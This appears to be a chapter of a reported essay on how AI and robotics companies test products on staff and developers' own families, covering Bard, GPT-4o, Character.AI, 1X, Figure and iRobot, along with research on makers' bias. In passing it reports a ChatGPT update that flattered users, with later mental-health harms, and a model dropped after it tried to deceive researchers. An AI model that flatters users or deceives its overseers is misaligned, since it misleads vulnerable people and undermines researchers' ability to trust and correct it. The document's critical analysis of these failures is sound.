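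A bad forecast of popularity can also affect safety, because a team that expects a small audience has less reason to look for rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, then with 100,000 users it would harm ten people, and the company might reasonably hope to find and fix the fault before it harmed many more. With the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had by late 2025, the same rate would mean 80,000 people harmed.

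### Bard's 80,000 testers

Google announced Bard in February 2023, and later that month Pichai asked employees to "pressure test" it, according to CMSWire. He asked each of them to spend at least two hours on it. If all 80,000 who took part did so, they used Bard for at least 160,000 hours in total. Google also invited 10,000 outside testers from a variety of backgrounds.

The staff found many faults in Bard. Bloomberg's report, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal discussions and 18 current and former workers. In the discussions, one employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One wrote that when they asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious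 injury or death. Futurism reports that in February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and added "please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw.

In March, Gennai, who had reviewed Lemoine's claims the year before, overruled her own team's risk assessment that Bard wasn't ready, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Google released Bard that month, labelled as an experiment, with prominent disclaimers. On launch day, Pichai told staff that "things will go wrong".

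9to5Google reports that Gennai told Bloomberg the decision hadn't been hers alone. She also defended it by saying that Bard was a preview and that demos didn't normally go through those review steps. An anonymous Google source who spoke to Fox Business for *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* dismissed this defence in crude terms.

The leaked messages make the decision to launch Bard look worse than the evidence can establish. Nearly 7,000 people saw the plea not to launch, and many agreed with it, but nobody has published how many. The ratings of all 80,000 testers are also unpublished, and most of those testers may have been satisfied. Some of Bard's faults were common to every chatbot of the period, and ChatGPT was already giving the public confident but wrong answers. None of these reports identifies a pilot or diver who was harmed by following Bard's advice.

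Gennai's defence has some force, because a warning may lead people to check an answer before relying on it. But a wrong answer about scuba diving is just as dangerous to someone who trusts it, and calling Bard a preview didn't limit how many people could be exposed to it. The larger weakness was that Google let an executive set aside her own team's assessment while the company was racing to catch up with a rival. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics. Google replied that it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

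### Nine days to test GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI was in a similar race. It scheduled the first demonstration of its model GPT-4o for 13 May, the day before a Google event. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that teams had nine days for the safety assessment and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish it. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, but this time she said the date couldn't change.

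OpenAI's safety team preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to launch. After the launch, a researcher found that it seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI said that those later tests had a methodological flaw, that it had followed a deliberate process, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because someone whom a chatbot has misled may never find out.

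The same reporters heard that many staff thought OpenAI's next major model, o1, wasn't ready for its release that September, and that some found it too inconsistent and not safe enough. Altman pushed for a quick launch, partly to impress investors, and management overruled the objections. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely. Much of the reporters' account comes from anonymous sources, who may have described arguments they lost in a way that favoured themselves.

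### GPT-4o and the version called HH

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared the update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew for flattering users. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the few with the best scores with some customers. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out. It then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check.

OpenAI published its account a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) appeared in the *New York Times* that November, after the newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In both accounts, testers had misgivings and the company launched anyway, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

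| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers noticed | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style | Model Behavior found it too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user |
| Whether they identified flattery as the problem | No one explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for a while | Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss it |
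| What counted in favour of launching | Good scores on most tests, and a small group of users who liked it | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day |
| The version that replaced it | Had "more balanced responses" | Was also too flattering, as Altman seemed to admit |

Both accounts could be literally true, since a discussion on Slack may never become a formal finding. But OpenAI mainly needed better tests if the testers couldn't say what was wrong, and also needed to give their opinion more weight if they had already diagnosed the problem. The employees had an interest in saying they had been right, and OpenAI in making the warning sound vague. The newspaper's account is more specific, and three people supported the detail about the Slack channel, so the warning was probably clearer than OpenAI made it sound.

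The customers' approval was poor evidence because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then tested the model partly by checking whether users liked it, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to pass such a test. A larger sample would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for flattery, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

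OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it restored the March version, GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, though GG also flattered people.

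The most serious harms took much longer to appear than the complaints about HH. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents have sued OpenAI. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The cases suggest a broader weakness in how ChatGPT treated vulnerable people, which neither the vibe check nor the customer test could easily have measured.

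### Why staff warnings lost

Staff testers seem fairly good at spotting what is wrong with a system. Bard's testers wrote that it gave dangerous advice, and the team that checked HH said it flattered people. Managers launched both systems anyway, and reporters heard a similar story about o1.

OpenAI's staff were worse at predicting how people would respond to ChatGPT. Familiarity seems to affect people's judgment differently depending on what they see. Google employees who commuted in its self-driving cars watched them drive well day after day and soon trusted them too much. OpenAI's staff spent months watching a chatbot make mistakes and underrated it. Both groups drew natural conclusions from their experience, and neither was careless or ignorant.

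Managers also had to weigh different kinds of evidence. HH had good scores and customers preferred it, but some colleagues disliked how it talked. Numbers are easier to defend in a meeting, but OpenAI later admitted that the testers had noticed a problem that its measurements didn't cover.

Public evidence probably exaggerates how often companies ignore such warnings. Employees have little reason to leak a warning that led to a quiet fix, and mistaken warnings soon stop getting coverage. Nobody outside the companies knows how many warnings staff raise, how many managers act on, or how many are false alarms. Companies also can't act on every objection, since they might never release anything if they cancelled each launch that some employees opposed.

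Some managers do act on what staff trials find. Google changed its plan for cars after seeing video of a driver asleep at freeway speed. The danger was obvious, and the feature wasn't yet on sale. In 2026, OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model that misbehaved during internal use, and it reportedly dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after the model tried to deceive researchers. In each case, staff could point to specific behaviour. It is harder to prove that a chatbot is too charming, especially when customers like the charm.

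OpenAI promised to let such warnings block a launch. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before its release. This would add testers from outside the company, but the volunteers would probably be enthusiasts. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Turley, by then head of ChatGPT, warned all staff that a newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

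### What staff trials miss

**People in crisis.** After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. If staff resembled the public, a team of 20 testers would have about a 1.4% chance of including at least one such person, and a company would need roughly 4,300 testers for a 95% chance. The real chance of identifying someone in crisis is probably lower, because people in a severe crisis are unlikely to be at work testing software, and a struggling colleague may not want to say so in a bug report.

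Staff can partly make up for this by imagining someone unlike themselves. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was worried that people were turning to chatbots when they were vulnerable. She asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff can find such problems without being ill themselves if they know what to ask, but telling them to use a chatbot for a few hours doesn't teach them that.

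**Long use.** OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which a few hours of testing are unlikely to reveal. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more. Two founders talked to the ChatGPT prototype all day. The team later saw use like theirs as a sign that the product had staying power, but the study suggests it could also have been a reason to ask how the founders were doing.

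Outside testers showed signs of attachment too. In 2024, OpenAI gave some of them early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. They said "thank you" to the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

Staff trials can miss problems that appear under hostile use, because most employees want the product to work and have no reason to attack it. Google (2022) wrote that a year of internal testing had improved LaMDA significantly, but that experts who then tried to break it found more harmful outputs, some subtle. A company can hire people to attack its product, but they still have to think of the attacks that outsiders will try.

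**Children.** Lemoine told Tiku that Google was testing two LaMDA models, called Cat and Dino, for talking to children. One could take on personalities such as "Happy T-Rex". Google denied testing any part of LaMDA for this purpose and said the models were internal research demos. Adults who test such a model learn little about whether a six-year-old would believe what it says. Some developers have let their own children try prototypes, and others have put robots in employees' homes.

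## AI prototypes in the homes of the people who build them

Few household tests are documented, because often the only record is a parent's memory. Staff trials produce bug reports and chat logs, and they involve colleagues who may talk to reporters. Most public accounts of household tests come from executives, who were usually promoting a product at the time. Nobody outside the companies knows how many developers take unreleased systems home, or how many tried it once and stopped because a child got upset.

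It also matters whether the system had already been released. Some executives have described letting a child use a released product, in one case despite the company's own age limit. Such cases can show how someone generalizes from his own family to everyone else's, though they aren't household tests in the strict sense.

| Home | System | Status at the time | Who told the story |
|---|---|---|---|
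| Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy | A chatbot, probably GPT-4 | Probably unreleased | Khan |
| Employees of the robot maker 1X | NEO, a humanoid robot | Unreleased | The company |
| Employees of the vacuum maker iRobot, and paid volunteers | Development versions of a Roomba | Unreleased | Reporters, after images leaked |
| Karandeep Anand, chief executive of Character.AI | The company's chatbot app | Released, but closed to under-13s | Anand |
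| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | A personal AI agent | Unclear | Zuckerberg |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | None so far | ChatGPT is on general release | Altman |

The iRobot story is the only one that the people involved didn't choose to tell, and the only one in which something clearly went wrong.

### Khan's New Year's story

Sal Khan saw GPT-4 long before the public did, though he didn't build it. OpenAI approached him in the summer of 2022 because it wanted trusted partners for the launch and because Khan Academy had thousands of biology questions on which to test the model. OpenAI later gave about 30 of his staff access.

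In *Brave New Words*, Khan (2024) describes the afternoon of New Year's Day 2023, when he and his 11-year-old daughter, Diya, put a laptop on the kitchen counter and began a story about Samantha, an influencer stranded on a desert island. Diya typed a question to Samantha, and the model replied in character. When Diya suggested turning Samantha's scarf into a hammock, the model replied that the scarf was a designer piece and might get ruined.

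OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, so if this was GPT-4, Diya used it about ten weeks early. Khan doesn't name the model in the scene. Big Think's *Khan Academy’s founder on how AI can supercharge “mastery learning”* reports that they used ChatGPT, which had been public for a month. However, Khan immediately explains this "incredible scenario" with the story of his early access to GPT-4, which would be an odd way to introduce a chatbot that anyone could use. He also uses the name "ChatGPT" loosely. In the same chapter, he writes that he asked "ChatGPT" for a Declaration of Independence in the style of Dr. Seuss, months before ChatGPT's release by his own account. He probably did try GPT-4 with his daughter before its public release, but the book isn't conclusive.

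The useful findings from Khan's early access came from his team. Gizmodo reports that they noticed GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics and told OpenAI, whose developers traced the problem to badly labelled training data and fixed it. The afternoon in the kitchen mainly showed that the model could stay in character and that an 11-year-old would enjoy it.

Khan writes that in 2022 he was already worried about companies collecting children's data and about the "potentially addictive quality" of the technology. The afternoon could have been a chance to look for signs of that quality. Two of the replies he prints from it end with a request for Diya to write more of the story. These requests may just be a normal part of a shared game, and one afternoon with her father beside her couldn't show whether the system would keep a child at the screen for too long.

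### A six-year-old on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, from Disney figures to a self-described therapist. Anand became its chief executive in 2025. That July, CNN reported that he and his five-year-old daughter would open the app when she came home from school so that she could chat about her day with her favourite characters, including a librarian called Linda. The company's rules excluded children under 13, though it didn't check users' ages.

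By then the company faced several lawsuits from families. One came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot that, she alleges, encouraged him. Later that year the company announced it would stop users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Anand told TIME that the lawsuits did not affect the timing. One reason he gave was new research suggesting that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy, or at least that nobody fully understood them.

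In the same interview he said that his daughter, now six, was an avid user. She used his account and he supervised her. He said she now daydreamed by making up stories with a character she had created, and that she sometimes answered him hesitantly but talked to the chatbot "a lot more openly".

His daughter's enthusiasm for the app's audiovisual features gave Anand the confidence to bet the company on building more of them for young users, in place of open-ended text chats. One child's reaction at home thus helped shape what Character.AI would offer to many other children. The app had more than six million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on it.

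Anand deserves some credit. He was moving the company away from the product that had prompted the lawsuits, even though he expected to lose users over it, and he sat with his daughter while she used the app. But his reasons for the ban also apply to her. If nobody understands what years of chatting do to a 15-year-old, the effects on a six-year-old are unknown too, and a parent in the room can't see effects that take years to appear. The conversations he described also sound like the kind the company was about to ban for teenagers.

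Anand seems to have seen her openness with the chatbot as a benefit, and it may be one for a shy child, but it could also be an early sign that she would rather confide in software than in her father. He can probably read what she types, since the account is his. A consent monitor like the ones Oregon State University uses would have asked whether she minded.

### From one happy child to children in general

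A loving parent can sincerely misjudge a risk, as John Kolmer did with his polio vaccine. Anand relied on his daughter's enjoyment as well as his own judgement, but enjoyment is weak evidence that a product suits children.

Suppose a parent thinks it equally likely that an app is good for children and that it slowly harms them. A company that wants users to come back will try to make the app fun in either case. Say that 90% of children would enjoy the good version and 80% would enjoy the harmful one. After watching a child enjoy it, the parent should put the chance that the app is good at

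0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

That is barely more than the 50% the parent started with. The parent would have learned more if the child had been frightened or bored, because 20% of children would react that way to the harmful version and only 10% to the good one. Trying a prototype on one's own child therefore gives better evidence for holding it back than for launching it.

A record with no incidents is even less informative when a parent supervises. Suppose a child alone with a chatbot runs into something seriously upsetting in one session out of 100, and a parent sitting alongside prevents nine in ten of these episodes. Over 200 afternoon sessions, a supervised child has about an 82% chance of never having such an episode, compared with about 13% for an unsupervised child. The father could therefore see nothing wrong with a product that would upset most children who used it alone for that many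 sessions.

Anand's daughter also may not have used the version that teenagers got. CNN reports that Character.AI had changed its model for users under 18 to make them less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive material. Anand's account would presumably have run the adult model. If so, his daughter's good experience was evidence about the adult model used with a parent present, a setup few of the company's young users had. She was also much younger than the teenagers the company officially allowed, and a six-year-old's enjoyment of animated characters is weak evidence of how the product would affect a lonely 14-year-old.

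A company could run a better test without much expense if it gave the version meant for 13-year-olds to 13-year-olds from other families, had someone outside the product team talk to them, and followed up after several months. It could also decide in advance what would count as a bad result.

### Zuckerberg's kitchen and Altman's son

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that everybody should have a "superintelligent" AI of their own, and he uses his home life as an illustration. His AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for him, plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake each weekend, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. It also monitors his sleep and watches him exercise. His eight-year-old daughter writes code and makes videos with AI tools, and the two of them are designing a robot.

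Zuckerberg doesn't say in these passages whether other people could get the same agent. He presents it as something everyone "will have", which suggests that he was using an early or private version. But he doesn't describe a test. Nothing goes wrong in the stories about his daughter, whereas any real record of weekends with a new AI system would include some failures, even if only minor ones.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, asked Sherry Turkle, who founded an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies technology and the self, about the essay. Turkle asked what the AI is doing "that a loving father couldn't do" or wouldn't want to do. She said that most people are struggling to find a little more time with their children, and that Zuckerberg's plan would have them delegate things that others savour.

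Turkle questions whether the agent belongs in the kitchen at all, so her objection would hold even if the agent worked perfectly and kept every secret. Some of Zuckerberg's examples are still defensible. Few people enjoy ordering flour, and a father who hands that over may have more time to bake. The suggestions during the baking are harder to defend, because they come during the time together that the agent was supposed to free up. Neither Turkle nor Zuckerberg reports the child's opinion.

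There were also more ordinary reasons for caution. Osmonbekov points out that Meta makes its money mainly from advertising. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission began asking Meta and six other companies how they protected children who used chatbots as companions, and in January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. The company didn't respond to her request for comment.

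Sam Altman, by contrast, told the podcaster Laurie Segall in a 2026 interview that he would not let his son use AI "for a while". He said he hoped she wasn't letting her own son use it yet, and that he wanted his boy to "play in the dirt for now", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her*.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT is bad for children, just as a parent's permission would be weak evidence that it is safe. Altman's son had been born only the year before, and hardly anyone gives a chatbot to a baby. Altman said tablets and algorithmic feeds were the technology that had changed his mind as a parent. His advice about Segall's son is slightly stronger evidence, but it still reflects one father's general view of childhood, and he didn't cite any test of his product.

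### Training a robot in employees' homes

A home robot can upset a child, as a chatbot can, but it can also knock the child over, and it films whoever walks past. 1X, which has offices in California and Norway, makes a humanoid robot called NEO for household chores. When 1X (2024) announced a prototype, its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, called safety the "cornerstone" that let the company put it into homes with confidence. He told The Robot Report that 1X was placing a limited number of the robots in selected homes that year for research and development.

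1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) explains what the company wanted from such homes. Redwood is an AI model that controls NEO's arms, hands and walking. It has to pick up things it has never seen in rooms it has never entered, and since no home stays arranged in the same way for long, engineers can't prepare it for everything in a laboratory. They trained it on recordings of NEOs in the company's offices and in employees' homes. The process works roughly like this:

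1. A robot attempts a task, such as fetching a bottle, either by itself or with a person controlling it remotely.
2. The system records what the cameras see, the positions of the robot's joints, the forces on them and the movements it makes.
3. The model learns to imitate the movements from successful attempts.
4. From both successes and failures, it learns to predict facts about the scene, such as where its hands are and where the bottle is.

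A failed attempt is still useful to 1X because it provides data. But if a robot drops a glass in an employee's kitchen, someone also has to keep small children away from it.

Collecting training data differs from testing for safety, though the same robot could do both in the same kitchen. The announcement describes what Redwood learned to do, including bracing a hand against a wall while pulling open a heavy door. It gives no figures for collisions, breakages or falls, so it neither supports nor undermines Børnich's confidence about safety. It also doesn't mention the employees' partners, children or guests, who have to share the home with the robot whether the employee was delighted to host it or found it awkward to refuse.

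A remotely operated robot lets another person see and act inside the home. In early home trials of a later version, NEO Gamma, the robot balanced and moved its body by itself while human operators watched through its cameras and decided where it went and what it did, according to Maginative's *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots*. 1X said that customers would control when its staff could see their surroundings. In an employee's home, the operator might be a colleague, and some people would mind that more than being watched by a stranger.

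Redwood learned from these robots before they were released. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned to release NEO in 2026, according to *1X Technologies* on Kris Yotam's wiki. At the time, most tasks still needed a remote operator. Børnich said the company needed data from its early customers to make the robot more independent, so some of the data collection would move from employees' homes to buyers' homes.

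### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots that investors valued at $39 billion in 2025, fired its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, in September of that year. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in federal court in November, claiming that the company had dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. The incidents he describes involved staff at work, but he also says that the chief executive, Brett Adcock, had asked him early in 2025 "what it would take to put Figure robots in the home".

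Everything in his complaint is an allegation. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* and Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) set out the main ones:

- In impact tests in July 2025, the company's F.02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with 20 times the force at which people start to feel pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.
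- A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed the employee standing next to it.
- A robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.
- Employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training and without a reliable emergency stop.
- The company had no system for keeping track of near misses.

According to the complaint, the punch left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the refrigerator's stainless-steel door. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch and credits the website Futurism. But the Futurism article, Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*, quotes the complaint's "¼-inch", so someone probably misread the fraction.

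Gruendel also alleges that the company showed investors a thorough safety plan and cut it back after they invested. He says the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because of how it looked. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

The company's explanation also has problems. According to the complaint, Gruendel received a $10,000 raise and a warm review about a month before he was fired, and the company's stated reason at the time was a "change in business direction". But an unfair firing wouldn't show that the robots were dangerous. Gruendel is seeking damages, and in a June 2025 post he publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", which its lawyers may well bring up. The post was about the robot's battery, though, and came before the impact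 tests. The test records and his messages to executives would be much better evidence than either side's description of them.

If the allegations are accurate, counting injuries would have missed the danger, as it would have with Google's sleeping commuters. Nobody was hurt when the robot hit the refrigerator, but only because of where one employee happened to be standing. Gruendel set up a survey so that staff could report near misses anonymously, and some went to him directly, but a family at home has no safety engineer to tell. His comparison with an adult skull may also understate the danger in a home with small children. Worker-protection law may cover an employee beside a robot in an office, but not her children at home, since they are not workers.

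His measurements may not apply to the robot that Figure plans to sell for homes. F.02 had worked on a BMW assembly line. According to *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could* (Ngo, 2025), Figure presented F.02's successor, designed for household chores, a month after firing him, and consumers couldn't yet buy it that November.

### Who agreed to iRobot's cameras

A robot vacuum is much less likely to break anyone's skull, but it goes into rooms where people don't expect a camera. *Now A.I. experts have this warning about bringing tech into your home* (Pringle, 2023) describes how iRobot asked employees and paid volunteers to run development versions of its Roomba at home and gather data. The company used pictures from these vacuums to teach its products to recognise objects. It sent images to Scale AI, which hired workers around the world to label what was in them.

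In 2020, workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of these images in online groups where they discussed their jobs. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child. Guo (2022) first reported the posts in *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet*, and iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI.

iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the images didn't come from customers. They came from "paid data collectors and employees", who had signed consent agreements. The reporting leaves open which of the leaked images, if any, came from employees' homes. But the defence has the same weakness in either case, because it covers only the people who signed.

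MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) obtained copies of the agreements from testers. The positions of the people in a typical home were quite different:

- **The person who signed** accepted that iRobot could use video and images for purposes that included machine learning. The general agreement, about 1,300 words long, never said explicitly that other people would look at them.
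- **Other adults** didn't have to sign anything. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a group that campaigns against surveillance, said that the arrangement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home".
- **Children** couldn't agree. iRobot encouraged the signer to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, "including children".

The woman on the toilet was apparently a tester, so she had agreed to some filming, but almost certainly not to appearing on Facebook. The child had not agreed to any filming. HotHardware reports that each vacuum carried a green sticker warning that it was recording video. This would help a guest who noticed it, but not a child who couldn't read.

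The instruction to keep children away also conflicted with the project's purpose. iRobot wanted pictures from real homes because they are messy and full of people. Testers ran the vacuums several times a week for weeks, so a parent following the instruction strictly would have had to clear the children out of every room each time. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that a manufacturer can't simply "offload all responsibility" for privacy in the home to an employee or volunteer.

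Technical knowledge helped the signers only a little. One tester, Greg, was a software engineer who had tried more than 50 products before they went on sale. He expected some human review but was surprised at how much there was. Igor, who worked in IT for a bank, had understood that people would label the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but he was angry that a contractor had been able to export them. Another tester, who got a $30 gift card for three months of daily recording, admitted he had only glanced at the agreement because he wanted a free product.

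iRobot answered that tests meant for labelling had their own, more specific terms, and that it couldn't be sure the magazine's interviewees had taken part in the project that leaked. It said it had notified the people who appeared in the 15 images. It didn't answer when the magazine asked whether it would tell everyone else who had let its cameras in.

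## Experiments on how making something changes one's judgement of it

A developer who brings a prototype home has often spent months or years working on it. Psychologists have studied how making something affects a person's judgement of it, though mostly in experiments with storage boxes, paper frogs and toy helicopters. These suggest three ways attachment could make a system seem safer than it is. People may overvalue what they have made. They may judge a technology's risks to be low because they like it. And founders may feel about a company somewhat as parents feel about a child.

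### Boxes, frogs and Lego

The best-known experiments on the ownership effect are in *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011), named after the furniture company whose customers assemble their own purchases. In the first, 52 American students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected one already assembled, then bid real money for it. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so it made sense to bid what the box was worth to them. Three more experiments used similar bids.

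| What people made | People | Makers' average bid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who got the box ready-made |
| An origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami, and $0.27 for origami by experts |
| A small Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same makers for a partner's set |
| A storage box, finished or not | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps before the end |

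Participants who folded origami valued their own work almost as highly as strangers valued origami made by experts. Other people saw the participants' origami as "nearly worthless crumpled paper".

To check whether people overpay for their own crooked paper cranes out of sentiment, knowing that nobody else would, the researchers asked 14 more students to fold cranes, bid for them and guess what the average student at their university would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21. The sample is too small to settle much, but these students seem to have wrongly assumed that others would value their cranes as highly as they did. For AI, this mistake matters more than the inflated price, because a developer who makes it will expect the public to share his good opinion of a system.

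The effect weakened when people undid their work. In the Lego experiment, some students built a set and then took it apart. They bid 43 cents for their own set and 29 cents for their partner's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect weakened even though they could have rebuilt a set of 10 to 12 pieces very quickly. These students had also handled the pieces for longer than those who only built, so handling time can't explain the makers' higher bids. Norton and colleagues conclude that work makes people value a thing more only if the work succeeds. If that applies to AI, attachment should be strongest when a company decides whether to release a model, because the model is finished by then. A safety review halfway through development might meet less resistance.

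These were small experiments with small sums. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 58 cents for the 30-cent gap in the first one. Builders of a similar box also bid nearly twice as much in the last experiment as in the first, so the averages depend heavily on who is bidding. But the effect went in the same direction in all four experiments, which is more convincing than any single result. Norton and colleagues point out that they tested only cheap items, and that shared work may weaken the effect because no one person feels the result is theirs. Many people work on a large AI model, and someone who prepared a small part of its training data may not feel much like its maker.

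### Liking a technology and judging its risks

Overpaying for a paper frog is harmless, but attachment becomes dangerous if it also makes people underestimate risk. The evidence for this effect comes from research on the "affect heuristic", the mental shortcut of judging something by how one feels about it.

People tend to think of riskier things as less beneficial, although in reality risk and benefit tend to rise together, if anything, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In 1994, the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity judged its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes two experiments in which Slovic, Alhakami and two others tested whether feelings were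 responsible.

One experiment used time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on their feelings. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and air travel. About half of them had to give each answer within 5.2 seconds. For the average item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it, where 0 means no relation and −1 means perfectly opposed. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without.

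The time pressure was mild, since even the students without a time limit took only about five and a half seconds per rating. The result was also less clear when the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each student. The averages were then −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

In the other experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text dealt only with risks or only with benefits. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about the benefits.

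Feelings may influence people's judgements of risk, but these averages include many people who didn't show the effect. The texts changed the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

The information experiment has held up fairly well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier. So telling developers that their product is less useful than they hoped may not make them more careful with it.

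Efendic and colleagues also stress that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the pattern. For instance, people might reason that a very useful technology must be safe because the authorities would otherwise have restricted it. In another study by Emir Efendic of 143 people, judgements of risk were more closely tied to the examples people could recall than to their feelings, according to Newswise. A developer who has used a system for weeks without trouble may therefore be confident because she has few bad examples to remember, however she feels about the system. If so, reading incident reports might help her more than trying to be less enthusiastic.

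None of these people had made the technology they were judging. Linking making a thing to underestimating its risks requires combining the two lines of research, and effects shrink when they pass through several steps. In the first box experiment, assembling the box raised people's liking for it by about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary between people. If each standard deviation of liking lowered perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations, making something would also lower its perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, about 62% of a system's makers would then approve it when 50% of neutral judges would, a modest bias that would always favour release.

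### Founders and fathers in a brain scanner

In *Entrepreneurial and Parental Love*, Halko, Lahti and colleagues (2017) compared how founders' brains respond to their companies with how fathers' brains respond to their children. They recruited 21 male entrepreneurs who expected their firms to grow by more than 20% a year, and 21 fathers. Each man sent in pictures of his own firm or child and of another firm or child he knew, then viewed them in an MRI scanner for 30 seconds at a time. Between pictures he counted backwards in sevens, so that his reaction to one wouldn't carry over to the next.

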